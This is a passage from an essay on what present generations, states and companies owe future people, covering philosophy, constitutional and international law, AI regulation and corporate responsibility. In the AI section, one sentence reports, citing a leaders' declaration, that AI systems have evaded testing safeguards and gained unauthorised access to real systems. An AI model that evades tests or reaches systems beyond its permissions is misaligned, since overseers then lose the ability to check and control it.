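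We could set the number by how well people live now. If A's present citizens are at 50, perhaps they should leave their successors at least as well off. But then a poorer generation would owe its successors less merely because it was poor. We could instead compare future people with their own contemporaries, but then A would harm nobody by making everyone equally miserable.

Another approach gives benefits more weight the worse off the recipient is. Because so many people may live after us, and we could help nearly all of them a little, the approach could require the present generation to give up far more than seems reasonable.

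Meyer favours a standard of sufficiency, on which everyone has a priority claim to enough. *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity* (2023) also combines his notion of harm with such a standard. What counts as enough could depend on basic needs, such as food, that people must meet to have even a minimally good life. Richard Arneson and others object that any such line is arbitrary, since it is hard to see why someone just below it should have a much stronger claim than someone just above it.

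A threshold based on needs is less arbitrary for safety than for wealth. People whose drinking water gives them cancer are below any plausible threshold. But someone at 40 might have clean water and enough to eat, and just be much poorer than people could have been. So the threshold gives A a strong reason to contain its waste, and a weaker reason, or none, to choose the policy that leaves people at 70.

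The threshold notion also misses some harms to living people. Suppose a thief takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage, and the man's welfare falls from 90 to 85. The thief has surely harmed him, though he is still far above the threshold. Meyer therefore considers a disjunctive notion, on which an act can harm people either by leaving them below the threshold or by making them worse off than they would have been. This notion counts the theft as a harm. But if the threshold is 30, it still doesn't count the people at 40 as harmed, because they are neither below the threshold nor worse off than they would have been.

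The objection to an act may be stronger if the act both makes someone worse off and leaves them below the threshold. If the threshold is 50, a living child whom a leak takes from 70 to 40 would have both complaints, while someone who exists only because of the fast policy and is born at 40 would have only the second. Parfit thought this difference should not matter. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same disability in the same number of children. One would treat fetuses, and the other would advise women to postpone conception until a treatment had worked. Only the first would benefit children who were going to exist anyway. He thought the programmes equally worthwhile, and many people would agree.

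People can have a complaint about an act that turned out well for them. The philosopher James Woodward gives the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The man is glad he was not on it, but the airline still wronged him. In the same way, the people at 40 could still have a complaint about the fast policy even if, as a defender could also argue, they will be glad to be alive and would waive any right that stood in the way of their existence.

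### Rawls and just savings

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, a situation he called the original position. To cover future generations, he supposed that they also do not know which generation they belong to. They would then agree to save at the rate they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under this just savings principle, each generation must save enough for its successors to establish just institutions. Once these are secure, later generations need only preserve them, though Rawls adds that they should leave at least the equivalent of what they received.

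This would forbid A from leaving so much contamination that a later government could no longer afford courts and schools. It might not forbid a leak that kills ten farmers but leaves the institutions intact.

The people in Rawls's original position all belong to the same generation and cannot make their ancestors save, so it is unclear why they would agree to save for later generations. In 1971 Rawls assumed that they care about their descendants, which comes close to assuming the answer. He later required instead that they choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. Including every generation in the original position would not help much, because the principle they chose would affect which of them ever existed. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's thesis, *What we owe to future people*, concludes that no plausible version of the original position can include future people.

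Rawls's condition is still useful. The people of A would want earlier generations to have contained their waste, and they cannot easily explain why they should not contain their own. This argument from fairness does not require an imaginary meeting.

### Passing on what we received

The lack of reciprocity is less of a problem if people can repay their predecessors by giving to their successors. The philosopher Axel Gosseries has examined this idea of indirect reciprocity. In its most familiar form, each generation owes the next at least as much as it received from the one before.

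A benefit from one person does not obviously create a debt to another. A man who inherits a house from his aunt does not normally owe a house to his nephew. But clean rivers and working courts are different, because the people who left them to us usually meant them to last, and using them up would treat a shared inheritance as private property. Cormack tries to strengthen the argument by showing that generations depend on one another, since each entrusts its unfinished projects to the next.

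This supports a duty to pass on the land above the waste store in the condition A received it in. But if A had inherited a poisoned valley, the same reasoning would seem to allow A to pass it on poisoned.

### An objection from anyone in that position

The people at 40 would not exist without the principle that permitted the fast policy, so it is hard for contractualists to see how those people could reasonably reject it. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whose view Finneron-Burns supports, replies that the objection does not have to come from particular people. When we work out what employers owe to employees, we consider the interests that anyone in each position would have. Similarly, anyone who lives in A in 200 years will have reason to object to contaminated land. If A contaminates the land anyway, it wrongs each person who turns out to live there then.

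In *Navigating Nonidentity*, Martin (2024) argues that Kumar's practice of attributing objections to people by type does not fit contractualism. Contractualism is about what we can justify to actual individuals, and a description has no reasons of its own. If an employer learned that an employee lacked the interests employees usually have, it would be odd to keep treating her as if she had them. And a woman at 40 does not seem to have the objection that Kumar attributes to people of her type, because a different principle would not have given her a better life.

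Scanlon has said that he has no worked-out view, but that it is not obvious to him that people in this position have no objection. Their land is contaminated because of a policy that others chose, even if they would not have existed under any other policy. In *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem*, Katz (2018) suggests a compromise. He agrees that contractualists can show that the policy is wrong, but thinks they cannot show that it wrongs anyone in particular. This conclusion would be disappointing for a theory about what we owe to each other, but the company would still have to contain its waste.

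### Jonas on power and responsibility

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought traditional ethics was unprepared for technology that could affect the whole human future. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, tells us to act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth. He thought we should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones when so much is at stake.

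Jonas's model of responsibility is a newborn baby. The baby has made no agreement with us and can give us nothing, but it will die if nobody looks after it, and this is why we must. So for Jonas, we are responsible for future people because of the same inequality of power that seemed to exclude them from justice.

But a newborn exists, and Jonas wants to show that we are responsible for there being people at all. He relies on the claim that nature contains purposes and that purposes are good in themselves. Many philosophers doubt that nature has purposes in this sense, or that we could derive duties from them if it did. One can reject this part of his theory and keep the comparison with the baby. We would then be responsible for people who are going to live and whom we can harm, but not for making sure that there are any.

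### Scheffler on what we already value

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will each live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after our death. Most people would find this deeply depressing, and many of their activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher might see little reason to keep looking for a cure that would take decades to find. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value now depends on our expectation that other people will come after us.

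If he is right, we already have reasons to care whether future people exist and flourish, whoever they turn out to be, even if they never repay us and have no rights against us. But these reasons seem to depend on what we happen to care about. The company's managers might care only about their bonuses and be unmoved by the asteroid.

Meyer and others describe a duty that would bind these managers too. On their view, we owe respect to other people's projects and to the valuable things that earlier generations left for us and our successors, so we should not wilfully destroy the practices and conditions on which these depend. A manager who cares nothing for a forest may still have to leave it standing because his neighbours are restoring it for their grandchildren. He owes this duty to people who are alive now or have died, even though the grandchildren benefit from it.

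### Impersonal value and longtermism

Parfit thought at least part of the answer must be impersonal. It is worse if a million people live at 40 than if a different million live at 70, even though nobody is worse off. This is the simplest explanation of what is wrong with the fast policy.

An impersonal principle becomes harder to apply when the policies also affect how many people there are. Suppose the fast policy would produce two million people at 40. If we add up everyone's welfare, the fast policy now looks better, with a total of 80 million against 70 million for the cautious policy. A hundred million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would be better still, with a total of 100 million. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. He hoped someone would find a theory, which he called Theory X, that avoids it and also solves the non-identity problem, but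 Nedevska observes that nobody has found one that satisfies everyone. A does not have to wait for Theory X, though, because nearly every impersonal theory favours the cautious policy if it leaves just as many people much better off.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that in the most important decisions today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. Suppose ten trillion people will live if humanity survives this century. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save an expected 10 million lives. Few other uses of the same money could do as much good.

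David Thorstad has argued that such calculations greatly exaggerate the benefit. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If we could remove all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, the expected value would rise from v(1 − r)/r to v/r. The gain is v, the value of a single century. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the value rises from 4v to 5v. If it is 0.1 per cent, the value rises from 999v to 1,000v. The gain is the same however great the risk, because surviving this century only gives us the chance to face the same risk in the next.

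Longtermists can reply that the danger may not last. Let v be the value of one century of human life. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, the future is worth 0.8 × 1,000v = 800v. Removing this century's risk would increase that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk, and the case for it does seem speculative. Even if he is right, a century of human life is worth a great deal. His argument casts doubt on whether the far future should dominate our decisions, but it does not challenge the claim that people in 200 years matter as much as we do.

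### Extinction

Suppose a laboratory in A accidentally releases a virus that makes everyone in the world infertile and does no other damage. The last people die of old age about a century later. No future people could complain about this, since there are none.

This is awkward for views that rely only on the rights of future people. With the threshold at 50, the fast policy harms a million future inhabitants of A, while extinction leaves nobody below the threshold. A government that cared only about avoiding this kind of harm would therefore prefer extinction. Meyer accepts that his account may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one, and concludes that our ethics towards the future cannot rest on rights alone. Just savings and indirect reciprocity are similarly limited, since they cover what we should leave to our successors but not whether we should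 have any.

Finneron-Burns and Frick have argued that preventing people from being born is not what makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that these two philosophers' own moral theories are compatible with merely possible people having a claim to exist. But if merely possible people had such a claim, a couple who decided not to have children would seem to owe somebody an explanation, and most people would find this hard to accept.

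The laboratory has wronged the living by preventing billions of people from having children they wanted, and many will suffer terribly from knowing they are among the last. If the virus killed people instead, their objections would be stronger. A contractualist can therefore condemn almost any realistic way of causing extinction. The difficult case for contractualism is one in which everyone freely decides to have no children and lives contentedly to the end.

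Impersonal theories can condemn even this, provided future lives would have been good. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one only 80 million more, so the number of victims cannot explain his judgment. His judgment rests on the loss of everyone who would have descended from the survivors and of everything they might have achieved.

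Jonas would also condemn a voluntary end to humanity, because he thought we must never gamble with its existence. Frick gets a similar result without Jonas's view of nature, by holding that humanity is valuable for its own sake. On Scheffler's view, the last generation would have strong reasons not to end the human race, since doing so would undermine much of what it valued. But if all its members agreed to end the human race, it is less clear that any of them could accuse the others of wrongdoing.

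They might still wrong the dead. Many people in the past made sacrifices for their successors, and Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we would wrong them by letting those sacrifices go to waste, though Finneron-Burns disputes this. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains how such a duty could exist even if the dead have no interests now. If you promise a dying friend that you will publish her book, you still have reasons to keep the promise after she dies. The claim that past generations had a right that humanity continue requires further argument, because most of them never asked us for a promise and we never made one.

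The political theorist Catriona McKinnon offers a different argument, which holds even if extinction never happens. She argues that people need security over time to live lives of value, and that anyone who creates a means of extinction, or brings it closer, undermines that security. On her view, a family in B has a complaint against a laboratory in A that keeps such a virus in its freezer, even if the virus never gets out.

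## Do constitutions and international law fill the gap?

A family in B may have a moral complaint against a laboratory in A but no court to take it to. A's ordinary statutes offer the family little security because A's parliament can repeal them by a simple majority, and B's statutes have little force outside B. Constitutions are harder to change, and international law binds A from outside. Both already mention outsiders more often than one might expect.

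### Future generations in constitutions

In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) examined all national written constitutions, past and present, for references to future generations. They analysed the wording, assessed the provisions' legal strength, and studied their effects in several countries. As of 2021, 81 of 196 constitutions (41 per cent) referred to future generations. The 196 constitutions are those of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN) plus Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan.

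*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) dates the increase in constitutions that mention future generations to the early 1990s. Before then, the references were mostly in preambles, near words such as "liberty" and "posterity". Newer clauses more often contain words such as "needs", "protect" and "responsibility", and many of them concern the environment. Many African and formerly communist countries were writing new constitutions and drew on the language of international human rights. Donors also encouraged this, as when the International Monetary Fund urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations.

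In the 41 per cent figure, a preamble that only mentions posterity counts the same as an enforceable duty. Most of the current references impose duties on the state, and a few mention rights. As of 2022, Araujo and Koessler knew of no case in which a court had enforced an explicit recognition of future generations as rights holders. Courts had instead used the clauses when deciding what rights living people have.

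### The German climate ruling

The best-known example is *Neubauer*, which the German Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2021. Young people had challenged the Federal Climate Change Act, which required Germany to cut its emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not adequately specify further cuts after that. Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility towards future generations.

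The Court reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide while doing its part to limit global warming. Suppose the limit is 100 units. A country that emits 8 units a year for ten years has 20 left, enough for two and a half years at that rate. It would then have to cut its emissions abruptly, which would restrict people's freedom in most parts of life because nearly everything they do causes emissions. A lenient law today can therefore threaten the freedom of people who will be adults in the 2030s. The Court called this an "advance interference-like effect" and held parts of the Act unconstitutional. Within months, Parliament raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts to 65 per cent.

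So a clause that only imposes a duty on the state can still matter in court. But the complainants won because their own future freedom was at stake. The Court said that the state must also protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no fundamental rights now. The state therefore has a duty concerning them, but not one owed to them that anyone could enforce on their behalf as their right.

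Some of the complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The argument about freedom did not help them, because Germany would not later impose emission cuts on them. The Court left open whether Germany owed them any protection from climate change, but held that Germany had not breached any such duty.

Suppose A's constitution had a similar clause. A ten-year-old girl in A could argue that careless waste storage will force a later government to close off land that she would otherwise be free to use. A boy of the same age in B could not argue this, since A's government will never govern him. The people who will farm above the waste in 200 years could not argue it either, and by then it will be too late to store the waste properly.

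Other courts have been more cautious. Under Norway's constitution, natural resources should be managed to safeguard the right to a healthy environment for future generations too. In 2020 the Norwegian Supreme Court held that this provision has some legal content but that the threshold for enforcing it is very high. It upheld the oil licences that environmental groups had challenged. Verfassungsblog reports that a Brazilian Supreme Court judge referred several times to the rights of future generations and ordered the government to produce a plan against deforestation within 60 days. Another judge then asked for more information, which put the ruling on hold.

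A constitution is still the law of one state. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers could amend Article 20a, and if A repealed a clause like it, the buried waste would be as dangerous as before. Requiring a larger majority is valuable because it makes repeal less likely, but it does not make the clause the basis of the duty.

### Should future people have legal rights?

The young Germans were alive and could bring their own case. Someone who wants to sue on behalf of the unborn needs a court to accept that they have standing, the legal right to bring the case. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. Including the unborn may have made little practical difference, because the children could have sued for themselves alone.

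Legal academics seem fairly open to the idea. *Protecting Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) reports a global survey of 516 of them. On average, respondents wanted the law to protect future people much more than they thought it did, and many saw a reasonable legal basis for giving at least some future people standing. Courts could still reject a reasonable argument for standing, and academics willing to answer questions about future generations may be more sympathetic to them than the judges who would decide the cases.

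There are good reasons to hesitate before letting anyone sue on behalf of future people, who cannot tell a lawyer what they want or dismiss one who ignores them. An environmental group might ask a court to close A's reactor so that future people have clean land, and the company could reply that the same people will need the electricity and the wealth. Judges would then have to decide how much the present should sacrifice for the future, although voters disagree about this and judges have no special knowledge of it.

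The number of future people is another difficulty. If each had a right with the same weight as a living person's, and courts added these rights together, the living might lose almost every dispute. If courts gave future people's rights less weight, they would need to decide how much less, which constitutions do not specify.

In *Against Future Generations* (2022), the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys objects that appeals to the unborn can distract from people who are already suffering, especially in poor countries. A government may find it easier to talk about future generations than to compensate living farmers for damage it helped cause. This is a fair criticism of some speeches, but not of a rule against leaking waste, which would protect both the farmers and their descendants.

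Some lawyers share philosophers' doubts about whether people who do not yet exist can have rights. A legal system can avoid this question by imposing a duty on the state and letting living people or a public body enforce it. This would secure most of what future people need without requiring a court to guess their wishes. However, the enforcer may lose interest, and the people the duty is meant to protect will not be there to complain.

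The record of public bodies for future generations suggests that this weakness is serious. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, finds that most such bodies rely on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together rather than legally binding powers. According to the report, they can still influence public debate and make governments more accountable. But they are easy to weaken or abolish. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse a few years later. Hungary transferred the duties of its separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations to an ombudsman with weaker powers, who can still investigate, propose legislation and intervene in court cases.

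### The no-harm rule

International law has protected foreigners for longer. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. The farmers had no good way to sue the company, so the United States took up their case against Canada, and the two countries agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no country may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It awarded damages and set up a system to monitor the smelter and limit its emissions.

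*Trail Smelter* is the usual starting point for the no-harm rule, but it was a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already accepted liability for past damage, and the tribunal found so few international cases on pollution that it relied heavily on disputes between US states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, later gave the rule stronger support. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it recognised a general obligation to ensure that activities under a state's control respect the environment of other states. It also said that the environment represents the health of human beings,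 "including generations unborn".

The rule requires due diligence, which means taking the care that a responsible government would take in the circumstances, so a state is not liable for every accident. If A licensed the reactor carefully, inspected it, warned B about the risks and planned for emergencies, it might have met this standard even if an unforeseeable earthquake then caused a leak. If A never sent an inspector, it would be in breach. The harm must also be significant, so the harmless dust that settles on B's desert would not count.

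In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river. It held that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, whether the operator is public or private. The state must also assess a project's environmental impact beforehand if the project may cause significant harm across the border. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina as a treaty required, but it did not find that the mills had unlawfully polluted the river.

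The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed very unlikely disasters in its 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. On this approach, A cannot ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in B just because the chance is small. But the articles do not specify how much A must spend to avoid the disaster, and no treaty has made them binding as they stand.

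The practical results can be modest. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting up a plant at Sellafield that would make reactor fuel, because it feared pollution of the Irish Sea. The tribunal did not stop the plant, but it ordered the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work together to prevent pollution. The villagers in B might have hoped for more, though even an exchange of information would help them prepare.

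### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ applied the no-harm rule to the whole atmosphere in a July 2025 advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas. The judges held unanimously that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Custom arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, so a state that leaves a climate treaty still has this duty.

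The standard is again due diligence, but the Court called it stringent because the threat is so serious. Its requirements depend on a state's capabilities, the available science and the relevant international standards. A rich state with good laboratories has to do more than a poor one. States must assess the risks, cooperate with one another and take precautions even where the science is uncertain.

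Several states had argued that they were not responsible for private activity, which produces most emissions. The Court answered that a state can breach its own duty by failing to regulate the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. Licensing oil exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may also be wrongful. In such cases the state is responsible for its own failure to take care, not for the company's conduct, and the company does not itself break the no-harm rule.

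The Court also held that each state owes its duty to protect the climate to all other states. A landlocked country could therefore object to another country's emissions even if it had suffered little harm. This rule makes sense for an atmosphere that everyone shares, but it may not extend to a reactor that threatens only one neighbour.

Future generations had a smaller place in the opinion. The Court described the living as trustees who should pass on dignified conditions of life, and said that states must consider future people's interests when they set climate policy. But it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate source of obligations, and it did not give future people claims of their own.

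An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it carries great weight because the Court is explaining law that does bind them. National courts can rely on it, and governments that ignore it may find their arguments harder to defend. But people in B cannot enforce the opinion as an order to shut the company down.

### What the UN texts require

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Declaration promises to safeguard the needs and interests of people who do not yet exist. Just Security (2024), a law and policy journal, describes the Pact as non-binding, and the Declaration is no more binding. A state that broke the promise would not in itself breach a legal obligation, as it would by breaking a treaty.

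The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023) go further by stating that future people have human rights that states must respect. However, legal and human rights experts, not governments, adopted the principles. The experts meant to set out what existing law implies. A court may find their reasoning persuasive, but it has no duty to follow the principles.

Leaders have begun to make similar statements about artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 September 2026, at the UN in New York, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration on the most capable AI systems. In it, leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to agree on common standards and ways to report serious incidents.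 They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help to verify compliance. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), 22 leaders had endorsed the declaration, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

The declaration creates no legal obligation, no agency and no testing regime. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that it says people must develop and use AI in line with international law. This implies that some of that law already applies to AI. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, which should temper expectations, since states can choose whether to adopt the IAEA's safety principles for most of their activities.

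WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the initiative. But the day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An institution without the United States could still set standards for its members, but it could not inspect American laboratories without American agreement.

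### Must states already regulate the risk of extinction from AI?

If states already have a duty to regulate, they do not need a new treaty to acquire one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law requires states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely this is.
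2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
4. So states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

On the first step, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe might not end humanity, but it would kill enough people to engage the right to life. They also say experts generally accept that the risk is not zero, but that is too weak a threshold because hardly any new technology has zero risk. They cite a better one from an opinion in which the law of the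 sea tribunal required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The expert warnings probably meet it. According to the leaders' declaration, AI systems have also recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which is some evidence that control can fail, though not that extinction is likely.

The second step is the most vulnerable. Druzin and colleagues point to many environmental treaties and to rules on food, chemicals and public health, and argue that precaution now extends beyond the environment. But they also cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks precaution applies only to the environment. Others read it as allowing states to act under uncertainty without requiring them to. On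 that reading, it would help a government defend an AI law against a trade complaint but would not oblige any government to pass one.

A stronger version of the principle would require developers to show that their systems are safe before a state allows them on the market. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers know the most about their own products, but they accept that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to shift the burden of proof in this way in the Pulp Mills case.

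Critics of AI regulation argue that precaution ignores the harm done by delay. AI might help to cure diseases, so slowing it down could also lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a risk, not weighing every benefit against it. They add that even the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts a version of it for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good reply if the measures are safety tests or secure laboratories, but it is less convincing if the only effective measure is to stop development, since people who die for lack of a cure have a right to life too.

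The third step has more support. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because the authorities had known of the danger and done too little. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies. But experts had warned about that particular tip and methane explosions were well understood, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI would cause extinction.

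Druzin and colleagues also rely on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, but it upheld the complaint on other rights. The case shows that a distant threat can fall within the right to life, but also that a breach is hard to prove before the threat arrives, and if the threat is extinction, nobody could bring a case afterwards.

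Foreigners face a further obstacle, because a court may find that a state they accuse of harming them has no jurisdiction over them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious harm that activities on its territory cause to people abroad, and Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024. It rejected climate claims by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, holding that those countries did not have jurisdiction over them under the European Convention on Human Rights.

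Even if the first three steps succeed, the conclusion is quite weak in practice, because states have considerable freedom to choose how they protect life. One government could require developers to report their safety tests and claim to have done enough, while another could require licences. Druzin and colleagues say that states must at least assess the risk and set up an effective legal framework. A government that refused to assess the risk would therefore be in breach, but many governments would say they had assessed it.

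The argument could do without much of the second step, because the no-harm rule already requires due diligence, which on the International Law Commission's approach covers unlikely disasters. If AI developed in A could seriously harm people in B, A should assess the danger and regulate the developer, whether or not precaution is a general principle. The rule developed in response to physical damage to the environment, so a court would have to extend it to harm from software. That is a smaller extension than the one Druzin and colleagues ask for, because disabling a hospital can be as deadly as poisoning a river.

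### From the victim to the company

International law usually applies to the company only through its government. Druzin and colleagues accept that private developers have no direct obligations under current international human rights law. However, the UN has asked businesses, in published principles, to respect human rights, and some national courts have made demands of companies directly. If A fails to regulate the company, A may be in breach of international law even though the company has broken no law that applies to it.

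The villagers in B first have to persuade B's government to take up their case, which it may refuse to do if it dislikes them or wants A's investment. B then needs a court that can hear the case, and the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Even if B wins, the company doesn't have to do anything until A obeys the judgment and changes its law. People not yet born have no government to take up their case.

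Human rights treaties offer a shorter route, but only in some countries. The United States has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and binds states regardless of treaties. That may establish the obligation, but it does not provide a court to enforce it.

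### Why would consent bind?

Treaties bind the states that agree to them. Customary international law is less voluntary, since new states inherit most of it, but on the usual view a state that persistently objects while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it. In 1927 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice said that the rules binding on states come from their own free will. If this is right, one state has legal obligations to another largely because it has accepted them, and a government that wants fewer obligations can withdraw from treaties whose terms allow it, as the United States has twice done with the Paris Agreement on climate change.

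But A's consent cannot explain everything. Suppose A and B agree in a treaty to keep their reactors safe. A is bound because states must keep their treaties. A second treaty in which they promised to keep treaties would not explain why they must, because we would then need a reason to keep that one. So some rule must bind states without their having agreed to it. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers presuppose such a rule, namely that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. Presupposing this rule may be enough to make sense of legal argument, but it gives A no moral reason to comply.

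A promise usually gives a moral reason, so perhaps A's government should keep its treaties because they are promises. In that case, a moral duty supports the law, and B's people depend on that duty, which no treaty created. But if a dictator in A signed the treaty fifty years ago, it is not obvious why his promise should bind A's present citizens, even though their state is legally bound. They may have a better reason to keep the treaty if it prevents harm that they would have had a duty to prevent anyway.

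Consent works even less well for future people. A and B could agree to end their treaty tomorrow. The people who will live beside the waste in 200 years are not parties to it, so the law does not require A and B to consult anyone on their behalf.

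## Do companies owe more than compliance with the law?

International law mostly binds A's government and applies to the company only through A's own rules. The company's managers might conclude that they owe the people of B only what A's statutes require. Some economists would add that managers who did more would wrong the company's owners.

### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this view in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that a corporate executive works for the owners, who usually want to make as much money as possible. If he reduces pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify, he is spending other people's money. Shareholders pay through lower profits, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor doing the same, because she would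 be spending her own money.

But Friedman expected executives to respect their society's "ethical custom" as well as its law, which concedes a lot to his critics. If custom in A condemns poisoning people, the company must not poison the people of B, even if no statute forbids it. Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory* suggests that much of the disagreement between Friedman and his critics is then about what ethics requires. This goes a little too far, because custom is only what people in a society accept. A's customs might demand care for compatriots but tolerate indifference to foreigners.

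At the end of the essay, Friedman leaves out custom and says business should increase its profits within "the rules of the game", which he explains as open and free competition without deception or fraud. Under this version, a company that hid a leak might break the rules, but one that leaked openly and legally might not.

In *Do Corporations Have Any Responsibility Beyond Making a Profit?*, the political theorist Norman Barry objects to critics who want business to do more than conventional morality demands. Conventional morality forbids people to endanger their neighbours, so the company could accept Barry's limit and still owe the people of B more than A's statutes require.

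### Stone on the limits of law

Friedman's view is most attractive if legislators can recognise harm in time and companies then obey. The American law professor Christopher Stone doubted both in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). Legislation usually comes after the harm. A new chemical, for example, may make people ill for years before anyone identifies the cause. Even then, as Common Dreams' *Commons Exposed* (2009) points out, the government cannot punish conduct that no law forbade at the time. Companies also lobby over the rules that will bind them, and they know more about their products than the officials who draft those rules.

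Penalties often fail to reach the people who made the decision. Hirschtick (1976) explains in *The Conscience of a Corporation*, a review of Stone's book, that a fine costs shareholders money without directly affecting managers. Stone concluded that "the people who call the shots don't bear the risks" (reprinted by the Cato Institute). A court may struggle to find out who was responsible, because a division with its own profit target to meet may not report bad news to senior managers. Courts have often accepted those managers' ignorance as an excuse. If a court does hold a manager liable, insurance may cover the cost.

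Larger fines could help, but Stone thought lawmakers would usually set them only high enough to recover the damage or the illegal gain. If a company makes $10 million by breaking a safety rule and has a one in four chance of having to give it back, it keeps $7.5 million on average. At those odds, the fine would have to be at least $40 million to remove the incentive.

Stone also answered the argument that managers have promised the owners a profit. Even if they have, he did not think they had promised to pursue it "in every way possible". Similarly, someone who promises to get a friend to the airport on time has not promised to drive through a crowd to do it.

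Most of Stone's proposals would need legislation. He wanted the largest companies to have directors who represented the public, and companies in heavily polluting industries to appoint a senior officer for environmental affairs. Companies would also have to study the effects of significant decisions before making them. The law would require managers to find out about dangers without specifying in advance what to do about each one.

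Stone makes a good case that the law cannot specify everything a company owes and that penalties cannot be relied on to enforce it. But a gap in the law does not by itself create a duty. The people downstream must already have a claim against the company, as the repeal argument suggests they do.

### Heath on market failures

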